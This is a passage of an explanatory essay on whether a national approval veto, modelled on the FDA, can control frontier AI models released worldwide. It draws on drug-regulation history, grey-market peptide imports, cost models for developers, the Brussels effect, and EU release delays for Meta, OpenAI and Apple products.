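# Can one country's veto bind AI models released worldwide?

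## Drug approval and the power to refuse a product

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and a government agency must accept the results before the firm may sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated new medicines this way since 1938, and dozens of other national and regional agencies, including the European Medicines Agency, now do the same. Researchers, legislators and AI executives have recently proposed a similar system for the most capable AI systems, usually called "an FDA for AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would form an agency that licenses AI work above a certain level of capability and can revoke the licence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes him and several others with similar ideas.

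The FDA's refusals are easier to enforce because medicines are physical goods that firms badly want to sell in rich countries. A Danish or Indian company that wants American revenue has to satisfy American officials, and its pills have to cross a border where officials can stop them. An AI model may run on a server in another country or exist as a file that anyone can copy, so refusing to approve it might do very little to keep people from using it.

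The FDA got its veto after a mass poisoning. Under a 1906 law, federal officials could inspect medicines and remove them only once they were on sale. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts how the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug. More than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it also required proof that the drug works.

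Thalidomide prompted those amendments. Other countries had already approved the drug, a treatment for morning sickness, when the FDA declined to, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects. The refusal made the agency's reputation and spared most American families, although *Certified Safe* counts 17 abnormal births in the United States that thalidomide caused. But the veto applied only in the United States, so it did not protect families in the countries that had approved the drug.

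### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product. The regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all, part or none of that step.

Governments often restrict market entry or require tests without doing both. A business may have to pay a fee or file a form before it opens, but not run any experiments. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain large AI models to report test results but gave officials no power to refuse a model. When a government combines the two, the regulator can dictate how a firm runs its tests, because the firm needs acceptable results to win approval. The firm also tests more than it would choose to, because the regulator's standard for launching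 a product is likely to be higher than the firm's. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the system's cost lies in those experiments and very little in the final decision.

The equivalent of the FDA's power for AI models is a release veto, which lets a government refuse or withdraw a developer's permission to offer a model to users. The proposals concern frontier models, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as general-purpose, expensive to develop, open to both good use and misuse, and capable of causing harm across whole systems. *Certified Safe* gives a shorter definition that is enough for most purposes, describing a frontier model as a generally capable model near the state of the art.

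Developers release such models in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and people use it through a website, an app such as ChatGPT, or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), so the provider can cut off a user's access. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, called weights, so that others can copy the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Nobody can then recover the copies the way FDA inspectors recovered the sulfanilamide.

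A developer's home country is the one whose courts and agencies have direct power over the company, its staff and its assets. A host country is one where people use the model but the developer is not based. When people in France use a model from a Californian company, the United States is the home country and France is a host country.

### One drug's way into the United States

Semaglutide, the active ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic, comes from the Danish company Novo Nordisk. The United States is a host country for Novo Nordisk, so the drug is a fair test of how the FDA controls a foreign product.

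The process starts with a sponsor, the firm that prepares the application, which need not have discovered the molecule. Having one identifiable organisation responsible for the application helps the regulator. Any drug under study in the United States must first be designated an Investigational New Drug, so the FDA knows about a product years before a patient can buy it. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in people who have it. The FDA sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm. The sponsor then combines the results with manufacturing data in a new drug application, and the FDA bases its decision on that application.

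The FDA's power also extends to foreign factories, which must register with the agency and accept its inspectors if they make drugs for the American market. The FDA has no police powers in Denmark or China, but for most purposes it does not need them. US law treats a drug from a plant that refuses inspection as adulterated, and the FDA may turn adulterated drugs away at the border. It does not have to win a court case first, because the statute lets it refuse a shipment that appears to be adulterated, misbranded or unapproved.

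Inspection and border control each catch some of what the other misses. Cathell (2026) reports in *Chinese drug manufacturer with CCP ties imported illegal GLP-1 into the US* that investigators conducting an on-site inspection traced semaglutide, an ingredient that had been let through at the border, to an unnamed lab that had not registered with the FDA.

Once the drug is inside the country, the FDA leaves much of the daily work of enforcement to insurers and doctors. Insurance pays only when a recognised provider prescribes something on the insurer's formulary, its list of covered drugs. An unapproved drug is not on that list, so its seller would have to find buyers who pay the whole price themselves. Carpenter and Ezell call the insurance market a de facto regulator for this reason. The AI Now Institute describes the FDA's "big stick" as its ability to stop companies from marketing a drug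 to physicians. It treats doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, since they can decline a product that the agency has let through too easily.

State professional boards turn this into an obligation. In June 2026, Alabama's medical board told physicians that they may not give patients an unapproved or research-grade peptide under any circumstances, or let nurses or assistants do it for them. Mondaq's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026) gives the text of the notice. Ohio's pharmacy board had advised in December 2025 that prescriber clinics and medical spas may not possess drugs labelled for research only, even if the patient consents. Both boards have authority over local professionals, though not over a factory in China.

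### Why a drug company stays on good terms with the FDA

Large drug companies rarely try to evade these requirements, and fear of a fine is only a small part of the reason. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly because patents run out, so its future profits depend on approvals it does not yet have. A firm that the regulator trusts is more likely to get approval and waits less time for it, which gives even a very profitable firm reason to behave well. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an earlier draft of the same argument, calls what is at stake "pipeline value".

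A simplified calculation, which is not one of Carpenter's own models, shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a firm could gain an amount g by hiding a bad result about one product. Let p be the probability that the regulator finds out, V the value of the products still awaiting approval, and d the fraction of V that the firm would lose through delays and refusals once the regulator stopped trusting it. Leaving other penalties aside, hiding the result pays only if

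g > p × d × V

With a pipeline worth $50 billion, a 10 percent chance of discovery and a 5 percent loss of pipeline value if discovered, the firm would need to gain more than $250 million from the deception for it to be worthwhile. This incentive deters Novo Nordisk but not someone selling vials from a website, who has no products awaiting approval and therefore an expected pipeline loss of zero.

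The FDA's leverage has limits even over large companies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose sponsors had promised to carry out further studies after approval. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, or 31 percent, even though they had other drugs in development and would have to deal with the FDA again. The most likely explanation is that they already had the approval, which was what they wanted most. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that the agency's power and the company's incentive to comply both peak before the product reaches the market.

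Market-access leverage is the pressure a country can put on a firm by threatening to close its market to that firm. The United States has more of it in medicines than any other country because its market is the largest. According to IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, the United States accounted for 53 percent of the world pharmaceutical market in 2025, up from 49 percent in 2021. IQVIA's *Top 10 Pharmaceutical Markets Worldwide, 2025* (2026) puts American sales at $906.5 billion and those of China, the next largest market, at $117.5 billion, although the Chinese figure covers only hospitals.

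The American share of sales is higher still for new medicines, the ones that need approval. EFPIA's *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), from the European drug industry's trade body, gives the United States 74.1 percent of sales of medicines launched between 2020 and 2024, against 15.6 percent for the five largest European markets combined. These figures are before rebates, which are large in the United States. *Measuring the Pull-Side Innovation Burden for Pharmaceutical Drugs by OECD Country*, Murphy's analysis for the US health department, puts the American share of revenue from new innovative drugs at 79.87 percent among the wealthy countries it covers. Cutting American revenue by 37.7 percent for rebates, while leaving every other country's unchanged, lowers that share to 71.20 percent. Japan is second, with 5.46 percent before any adjustment.

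People who speak of "an FDA for AI" tend to have this regulator in mind, the one with more than half of the world's revenue behind it. Britain's drug agency has a legal veto too, and Britain supplies 1.95 percent of the new-drug revenue in Murphy's sample. It can keep a drug out of British pharmacies about as well as the FDA can keep one out of American pharmacies. What it has much less of is the power to make a foreign company run an extra trial to please it. Exclusion and leverage are different powers, and a country can have plenty of the first with little of the second. (Whether a foreign AI developer would comply, make a separate version or leave depends mostly on the second.)

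### What gets through anyway

The drug analogy also depends on the claim that a state can stop physical goods. Semaglutide somewhat weakens that claim, because some of it enters the United States without going through the sponsor, an inspector, a doctor or an insurer.

Semaglutide is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. Since about 2025, Americans have bought fast-growing quantities of peptides that the FDA has not approved, many from makers in China. Sellers label the vials "for research use only", but buyers mix the powder inside with bacteriostatic water and inject it at home. ChinaTalk's *Chinese Peptides*, a podcast report, describes supplier-sponsored parties in Silicon Valley where guests learn how to mix the powder.

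The best figures on these online purchases come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in the Hindustan Times as *Chinese Makers of Fentanyl Ingredients Now Sell Bootleg Peptides to Americans*. According to the analytics firm Chainalysis, buyers spent an average of about $200,000 a month in cryptocurrency on grey-market peptides before 2025, and have spent more than $10 million a month in 2026. Some sellers pack many individual orders into one large box, which smugglers call a master carton, declare the contents as snacks or other ordinary goods, and have an associate in the United States send the parcels on. Customs officers in Cincinnati identified one such scheme in December 2025 and have since stopped roughly 400 attempts, which held nearly 6,000 pre-labelled shipments, or about fifteen per box. Across the country, officers made more than 2,400 seizures of illicit pharmaceuticals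 between October 2025 and the end of August 2026, including over 130,000 vials.

None of these numbers measures the size of the whole trade. Seizures count only what officers caught, and a rise could equally reflect harder searching or heavier traffic. Cryptocurrency is only one of several means of payment, and not all the buyers are American. Customs data, by contrast, are too broad. GZERO Media's *How China is supplying America's biohacking craze* reports that American imports of hormone and peptide compounds from China came to $328 million in the first nine months of 2025, up from $164 million the year before, but that category can include ingredients for lawful medicines.

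The figures still allow a rough comparison. Ten million dollars a month is $120 million a year, or about one part in 7,500 of American drug sales. The customs figure, scaled up to a full year, is around one part in 2,000. Both ratios understate the number of people involved, since a grey-market vial costs far less than the approved drug and wholesale import values are lower again. Even if the estimate were raised tenfold to allow for this, the trade would be under 1 percent of the market by value.

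Some products also get around the controls through licensed businesses. Compounding pharmacies are allowed to mix a medicine for a patient whom the commercial product does not suit. The Partnership for Safe Medicines says in *Fishy Peptide Freight* (2026) that some have broken the law by buying active ingredients from uninspected overseas plants. The Partnership campaigns for tighter control of the supply chain, so it is not a neutral source, but the case of the unregistered lab fits its account.

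The FDA can reach online sellers more easily than it can reach the makers in China. In August 2026 it sent warning letters to five online sellers. They had marked their products as not for human use, but their websites offered dose calculators and injection instructions, which the agency treated as proof of what the products were for. Mondaq's *FDA Balances Peptide Policy With Enforcement Against Unlawful Peptide Sellers* (2026) adds that one of the sellers stocked survodutide and mazdutide, two drugs still in clinical trials, so its customers could buy a medicine the FDA had not yet had a chance to rule on. If such sellers persist, the agency can ask for seizures and injunctions. US prosecutors indicted the Chinese company Anhui Rencheng Technology in 2023 over fentanyl ingredients, but it now advertises semaglutide on an English-language website, with guaranteed delivery to the United States.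 American officials spent years pressing China to act against companies that make fentanyl ingredients, but Chinese authorities have moved slowly, and many of the companies have survived.

A leak can also put pressure on the rule itself. CBS News' *FDA panel reviewing some peptides to consider loosening regulations for unapproved therapies* (2026) reported that an FDA advisory panel met in July 2026 to consider seven peptides that compounding pharmacies might be allowed to produce. The panel voted to recommend six, though its vote does not bind the agency. The health secretary has called himself a "big fan" of peptides, and it is hard to say how much the panel was responding to evidence and how much to the fact that people were already injecting them.

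Yet the veto holds for nearly everything else. Peptides escape it because they are cheap enough to pay for in cash and simple enough to use at home, so the buyer needs no one's help. An expensive cancer drug that is infused over several hours has to go through a hospital and an insurer. Carpenter and Ezell expect activity like the peptide trade at the margins of the regulated market, where they also place nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis. The drug veto works without complete control of the border because it governs the main channel, through which most patients get most of their medicine and nearly all the money flows.

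### When approval regulation can work

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this arrangement possible for medicines, most of which people take for granted when they draw the analogy. Regulators have an identifiable thing to regulate, the molecule, and the firms that develop and test it are well known. Scientists can measure the risks, such as liver damage, and know roughly where to look for them. A regulator can see that a test has taken place, and would notice if somebody developed and marketed a new drug in secret. The number of firms is manageable, and regulators can rely on the medical professions for help.

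They group the difficulties for frontier AI under three headings. Scope covers what counts as a new model, and who is responsible for it, when anyone downstream can modify it. Observability covers whether tests reveal the risks and whether a regulator can check that firms ran them properly. Enforceability determines whether a veto has any effect.

For the enforceability condition, Carpenter and Ezell ask how far circumstances allow unreported activity that should come under the regime to continue, whether it happens at home or happens abroad and undermines approval at home. The regulator needs a way to detect this activity, and there must be an organisation that the state can punish for releasing an unapproved product. Both depend on how the industry is structured. If many small labs can build a capable model, or if a lab prefers not to announce one, outsiders may never learn of it. If training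 a model takes a huge data centre, the companies that supply the computing power can see it happening, and the expense may limit developers to a handful that a regulator can watch.

Foreign activity makes this harder in three ways. Organisations in less regulated countries, some of them state-backed, may build their own laboratories and computing capacity. Laboratories may also leave countries with stricter rules for those where compliance costs less. And because a powerful model's harms could cross borders, Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines, where regulators already cooperate. They conclude that a national regime would remain constrained unless countries agreed on at least minimum requirements and some way to monitor development.

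They avoid calling any of this impossible, and their own history contains some counterevidence. European countries long had weaker drug approval than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think Europe's rules are the stricter of the two. The usual theory of a race to the bottom would have predicted that American standards would fall towards European ones. The convergence took decades, though, and all the governments involved wanted to regulate medicines.

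Most of this concerns models hidden from the regulator, but a host country may find a publicly known model harder to control. A developer abroad can announce its new system on its website, publish the test results and open it to users everywhere on the same day. The host country can then detect the model easily, but it may lack both an organisation within its reach and anything like the gate that doctors and pharmacies provide for drugs. The AI Now Institute judged in 2024 that no such gate to the market existed for AI companies.

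### The argument in four premises

A country that vetoes the release of a frontier model protects its people from the harm it fears if four things are true.

1. The market is worth the cost of compliance. What the developer expects to earn in the country exceeds what it would cost to run the required tests and make the required changes, so that it submits to the regulator and does not simply stay away.
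2. The state can exclude the product. If the regulator says no, the government can close the main channel through which people would use the model, and whatever leakage remains (use of the refused product inside the country by other routes) is small.
3. The harm comes through the excluded channel. The people at risk are at risk because somebody in the country uses the model, so that ending this use ends the danger.
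4. No equivalent product arrives by another route. Users who cannot get the refused model cannot turn to a different one that does the same thing and that the regulator has not reviewed.

For an ordinary prescription medicine in the United States, all four premises are close to true. The US market is more than half of the world's. Pharmacies and insurers keep the main sales channel closed to unapproved drugs. A drug harms the person who takes it, and in thalidomide's case her child, so a pill that stays in another country injures nobody in the United States. Patents keep direct copies away for years, and a rival molecule needs its own approval. In the peptide trade, the second and fourth premises are beginning to fail.

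Even with all four in place, the refusal protects only the country that issues it. The veto would bind a model everywhere only if the developer also withheld or altered the model in countries that had not objected. The FDA's refusal of thalidomide did not keep the drug from being sold in other countries.

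## When a foreign developer complies, makes a separate version or leaves

A developer facing approval regulation in a foreign country can meet that country's conditions for all its customers, meet them only in that country, or not offer its model there.

Market-access leverage gets a firm to obey inside the country that threatens to shut it out. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Scholars call it de facto when firms apply the rules worldwide and de jure when other governments copy them. People tend to confuse leverage with the Brussels effect because the best-known EU technology law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018, produced both. Website owners wanted European visitors, so they asked for consent before processing personal data, and many found it simpler to ask everybody. But a firm can fully obey a regulator and change nothing for customers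 elsewhere, as carmakers do when they put the steering wheel on the right for British buyers and leave it on the left for French ones.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose the host country can enforce its decisions, so that a developer that does not comply earns nothing there. The choice then depends on four amounts over the same period:

- V, the profit the developer expects from the host country
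- C, the cost of meeting the country's conditions, including sales lost to delay
- D, the extra cost of building and running a separate version for that country
- L, the profit the developer would lose elsewhere if it applied the conditions worldwide

A separate version earns V − C − D, worldwide compliance earns V − C − L, and leaving earns nothing. So the developer complies if

V > C + min(D, L)

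and it complies worldwide if L is smaller than D. The numbers below are illustrative and could stand for millions of dollars a year.

| Case | V | C | D | L | Separate version earns | Worldwide compliance earns | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap separate version | 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 8 | Separate version |
| Costly separate version | 15 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Worldwide compliance |
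| Small market | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −6 | Leave |

The two cases with a V of 15 differ only in the cost of a separate version, and that difference decides whether the regulator's demands affect users abroad. V plays no part in the comparison between D and L, so a large market can make a developer comply, but its size gives the developer no reason to comply worldwide. If the market were worth 150 instead of 15, the developer with a cheap separate version would still make one.

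V is also smaller than it looks, because it includes only the profit that depends on this release. A company whose new model is waiting for approval can go on selling its old one, so at first it loses only what the new model would have added. The loss grows if competitors win approval and take its customers. Calculating V means subtracting the cost of running the model but not the cost of training it, which the company has already paid. Unlike a drug company, which can usually make more pills, an AI company that is short of chips can turn a country away and sell the same computing time to somebody else, which pushes V towards zero.

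Delay is likely to be a large part of C. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. If a model earns its profit evenly over the year before a successor replaces it, 71 days is 19 percent of V. With a V of 15, that is 2.9, almost all of the 3 listed for C in the table. For a drug with ten years of protected sales, the same delay would cost less than 2 percent of the profit. An AI regulator that took as long as the FDA would therefore cost a developer a far larger share of its profit than the FDA costs a drug company, even if the regulator's tests were cheap.

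An outright refusal works differently from the conditions discussed so far, which a developer can meet. To obey a refusal, the developer only has to block users in the refusing country, so D is little more than the cost of the block. Withdrawing the model worldwide would mean giving up everything it earns elsewhere, which no firm would choose on commercial grounds unless those earnings were almost nothing. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) likewise thought the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act were generally unlikely to change products abroad, because their purpose is to remove products from the EU market. A release veto can still affect other countries, but mainly through the changes developers make to a model beforehand to avoid being refused.

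### What a market is worth to an AI company

A rough estimate for OpenAI shows how much a developer's choice depends on the size of the country. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in late 2026, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). In the EU, which has about 450 million people, ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users over the six months to September 2025, according to OpenAI's disclosures under an EU law on online platforms. A reasonable guess is that the EU accounts for 10 percent of OpenAI's users worldwide, but the exact share is unclear because the EU figure covers one feature, an earlier date and months instead of weeks.

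Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million of the subscribers are in the EU, that each pays $15 a month, and that half of this is spent on running the model. OpenAI would then take $1.8 billion a year from EU subscribers and keep $900 million, not counting income from businesses, software developers or advertising. Even if the EU demanded tests costing several hundred million dollars a year, OpenAI would earn more by complying than by leaving.

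Denmark, with about 6 million people, would account for roughly $12 million of that profit. A Danish regulator could ask for a modest set of tests, or accept the results of someone else's tests, without losing access to the product. If it asked for the testing programme that the EU could require without driving OpenAI away, OpenAI would lose money by complying.

Even the EU would have far less leverage over AI developers than the United States has over drug companies. The EU has a tenth of ChatGPT's users, which puts it closer to the position of Europe's five largest drug markets combined. A coalition would have more leverage. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2020 estimate that the EU and the United States together accounted for more than half of spending on AI.

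User shares can also mislead, because they describe the whole company, while V concerns one release. Meta's annual report for 2024 puts a little under a quarter of its revenue in Europe, which it defines more broadly than the EU. Nearly all of that revenue came from advertising on services such as Facebook and Instagram, and Meta keeps it whether or not Europeans can download its latest Llama model. Since Meta gives Llama away, V for a Llama release is near zero. A government would have much leverage over Llama only if its law let it threaten the advertising business as well.

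### Will EU rules change models elsewhere?

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012 and set out five conditions for it. The jurisdiction must have a large market. It must have the capacity to write and enforce rules, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or firms would have nothing to change. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be impractical for the firm to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

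In the terms used above, market size is V. Regulatory capacity determines whether the threat of exclusion is credible, and affects C, since a competent regulator wastes less of a firm's time. Strictness raises C and L. The inability to move away keeps V from disappearing once the rules take effect. The difficulty of dividing production is D.

Siegmann and Anderljung adapted these conditions to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. They thought the EU did well on most of them. Its market was large, multinational firms served much of it, and it had the capacity to write good rules. Those rules were likely to be among the strictest of any major jurisdiction, though China's might go further in some areas. They also expected demand for some of the affected products to be fairly inelastic, so customers would keep buying even if compliance made the products more expensive or less capable. If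 customers stopped buying, V would shrink and firms would be more willing to leave.

They were less sure about the cost of separate versions, which they expected to be high for some products and low for others. Much of the difference depends on what they call early forking, when a rule affects a basic feature settled near the start of development and a firm has to split its work early and then maintain two systems. A rule about training data could mean training a frontier model twice, while a rule about what the finished service may do often needs only a filter or a disabled feature for users in one region. D can therefore be large for one article of a law and very small for another.

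L can even be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers outside Europe may take EU compliance as a sign of quality, in which case a firm would earn more by complying everywhere, no matter how cheap a separate version was. They conclude that a de facto effect is likely for parts of the Act, above all for "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. For general-purpose models they think it likely in some cases, depending partly on whether compliance would require changes to training. Data protection offers some precedent, since a 2019 thesis they cite found that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users both the GDPR's right to have data erased and its right to take data elsewhere.

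Alex Engler was more doubtful. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, he distinguished AI built into international platforms from AI in more local software. LinkedIn could hardly change its recommendations for Europeans alone, because they draw on one network of users across many countries. A company that builds hiring software for clients in different countries already makes many separate models, so it could apply the EU's rules to only the European ones. Engler also doubted that software would behave like manufactured goods, because a factory saves money by running one conveyor belt for every market, while a programmer can vary code much more easily.

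A chatbot seems closer to the hiring software than to LinkedIn, because its users mostly do not interact with one another and the provider can switch features on and off by country. But the underlying model is shared, and retraining it for one region would be expensive, so a rule that affects training would make the chatbot more like the conveyor belt.

The two 2022 papers disagree about the effect of the proposed Act's requirement that chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine. Engler expected websites to adopt the notice worldwide because it is easy to add, while Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a weak effect because it is also easy to show the notice only to Europeans. Both D and L are close to zero here, so the calculation cannot predict what websites will do, and habit or reputation will probably decide it.

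The AI Act borrows its structure from product-safety law. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that governments which copy the Act may spread that approach at the expense of the EU's other aims for AI policy, including the protection of fundamental rights.

Events since 2022 better support the case for a limited effect, at least for frontier models. Developers have repeatedly responded to EU law by changing what Europeans get and when they get it. The clearest example of a wider effect is modest. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and thought about 20 more were due (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Anyone in the world can read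 these summaries, so there is no separate European version to make, but publishing them doesn't change the model.

The EU's own commitment to the AI Act has wavered too. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reported that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act because common technical standards were missing, and that a Czech deputy minister said companies needed breathing space. Firms have less reason to redesign a product around rules that may change. Siegmann and Anderljung based their most confident forecasts on the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties do not yet apply, so nobody can say whether the forecasts were right.

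### How often developers have held models back

GovAI's researchers compiled the only systematic count here, covering 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7 percent in the UK. No publicly released model came late to either market in the first five months of 2026, though developers limited several other models to selected organisations.

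The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 must count most EU and UK cases separately, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and images, audio and live video ran into more trouble than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

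GovAI acknowledges that these attributions are tentative, and its report has not been formally peer reviewed. The researchers worked from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators when their products are late. A comparison between the EU and the UK gives firmer evidence, because it does not depend on what the companies said. The UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left the EU, and its market is much smaller. Yet developers neglected the EU more often than the UK, which they would not have done if V had driven their decisions. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models. On this explanation, C was higher in the EU by enough to outweigh the larger market.

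The count cannot identify cases of the Brussels effect. If a developer changed a model worldwide to satisfy the EU and released it everywhere on the same day, the count would record only a release with no delay. The 89 percent of releases that arrived on time shows that complying was usually worthwhile or that the law required little, but not whether developers made separate European versions.

The count also does not cover every AI product. Euronews (2025) claimed that major technology launches typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States. This does not necessarily contradict GovAI's figures, because Euronews was describing a much broader set of consumer products and gave no comparable count. An assistant that reads a user's messages and acts in other apps raises legal questions that the model inside it may not.

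### Meta's missing models

Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. In June 2024 it said it could not upgrade its Llama products in Europe for the time being, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted. The following month it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

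When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence gave no rights over the multimodal models to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. They could still use products that others had built with those models, and the exclusion did not cover the text-only models. Llama 4 followed on 5 April 2025, a date that *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) takes from partner documentation. Its licence repeated the exclusion, and all its models were multimodal, so there was no text-only version that people and companies in the EU could use instead.

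Meta's stated reason is plausible, since GovAI found that the worst obstacles involved personal training data and formats other than text. But Meta's rivals sold multimodal models to Europeans under the same GDPR. They had subscriptions to sell, while Meta was giving its model away, so a fairly small legal risk would have been enough to make leaving the better choice for Meta. Its departure is therefore weak evidence of how heavy the burden was.

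### Stated reasons and demonstrated ones

A company's stated reason for withholding a feature can be weak, as OpenAI's voice feature for ChatGPT shows. OpenAI left the EU out when it extended the feature in autumn 2024, and reports said it had attributed this to the AI Act, whose Article 5 prohibits some systems that infer emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out that the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, so its connection to a consumer chatbot was unclear. The ban also did not apply until February 2025. OpenAI announced the feature for the whole EU on 22 October 2024, although Article 5 had not changed.

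Other delays also affected countries where the laws that people blamed did not apply. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's video generator Sora as a casualty of regulation when it was missing from both the EU and the UK, but the AI Act does not apply in the UK. OpenAI's agent dots, which carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, launched in September 2026. In mid-October Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) listed it with Apple's new Siri and Meta's assistant Muse as products that had largely not reached the EU. In December OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland at the same time. The AI Act alone cannot explain the delay in the UK and Switzerland. Their data protection laws, which resemble the EU's, might explain it, or OpenAI may simply have launched in stages. Even after the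 December launch, only American subscribers on the Plus plan could let dots authorise purchases through ChatGPT's wallet, so OpenAI evidently finds it cheap to vary a product by country.

Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, offers better evidence about causes. Apple announced it in June 2026 and said EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said it would have to let any virtual assistant read users' data and control their apps without adequate protection. It had proposed an intermediary program to manage that access, phased in over 18 months, but said the European Commission had rejected every proposal.

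The Commission denied that the law kept Siri AI out. Its spokesman said that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Both accounts can be true, because the Commission never vetoed Siri AI but did attach a condition that Apple did not want to meet.

Apple released Siri AI in the EU for Macs but not for iPhones. The same data protection law applies to both, but the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA and not the Mac's. The DMA's access duty therefore very likely affected Apple's decision, though this does not show that the duty is as dangerous as Apple says.

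A July 2026 decision about Google gives some reason to think that a compromise was available. The Commission had to specify how Android must open up to competing AI assistants. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the final decision kept twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft, but newly classed five of them as restricted and let Google run a certification scheme for access to them. This gave Google some of the control over rival assistants that Apple said it needed. However, the German site iphone-ticker reported in *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* that in early November Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and Apple had named no launch date.

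One explanation is that Apple was bargaining. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman believes it is holding Siri AI back so that frustrated customers will press the Commission to relent, according to SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*, a Czech account of his reporting. This is a journalist's interpretation, but the strategy would make commercial sense. The developer with a cheap separate version earns 11 a year by complying, so holding the product back for six months costs it 5.5. If this gives it an even chance of getting C reduced from 3 to 1 for the next ten years, the expected gain is 10, and waiting is worthwhile. If V doubles to 30, six months of waiting costs 13, which is more than the gain. Withholding a product from a large market is therefore expensive, though it costs Apple less than its European sales suggest, because most people who want an iPhone will buy one without Siri AI.

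A firm's absence is thus poor evidence that a country's conditions are unaffordable. It is also not necessarily a failure for the country, because a government that fears a product may be content if its developer stays away. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports the view that the EU is willing to accept delays for the sake of privacy and safety.

In all these cases the developer chose to stay out and enforced the exclusion itself. Apple disabled Siri AI on European phones, OpenAI decided which countries could open Sora, and Meta wrote the exclusion into its own licence. None of them was trying to serve Europeans against a government's wishes, so the delays provide very little evidence about whether the EU could have kept out one that tried to.

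## What a country's law can demand of a developer abroad

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose chatbot Italians were already using. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Apple, Meta and OpenAI had kept products out of Europe when they disliked the rules there, whereas DeepSeek offered its product to Europeans. A veto would be of little use if it bound only the developers who chose to respect it.

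International law lets a country make rules about conduct abroad, a power that lawyers call prescriptive jurisdiction. A country needs enforcement jurisdiction to seize money, search an office or arrest someone under those rules, and it normally has that only on its own territory.

The classic case began in 1926, when the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish people died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him, but the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey in 1927. It held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory, but that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. If the Lotus had sailed to Marseille instead,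 Turkey could still have charged the officer, but it would have needed France's permission to arrest him there.

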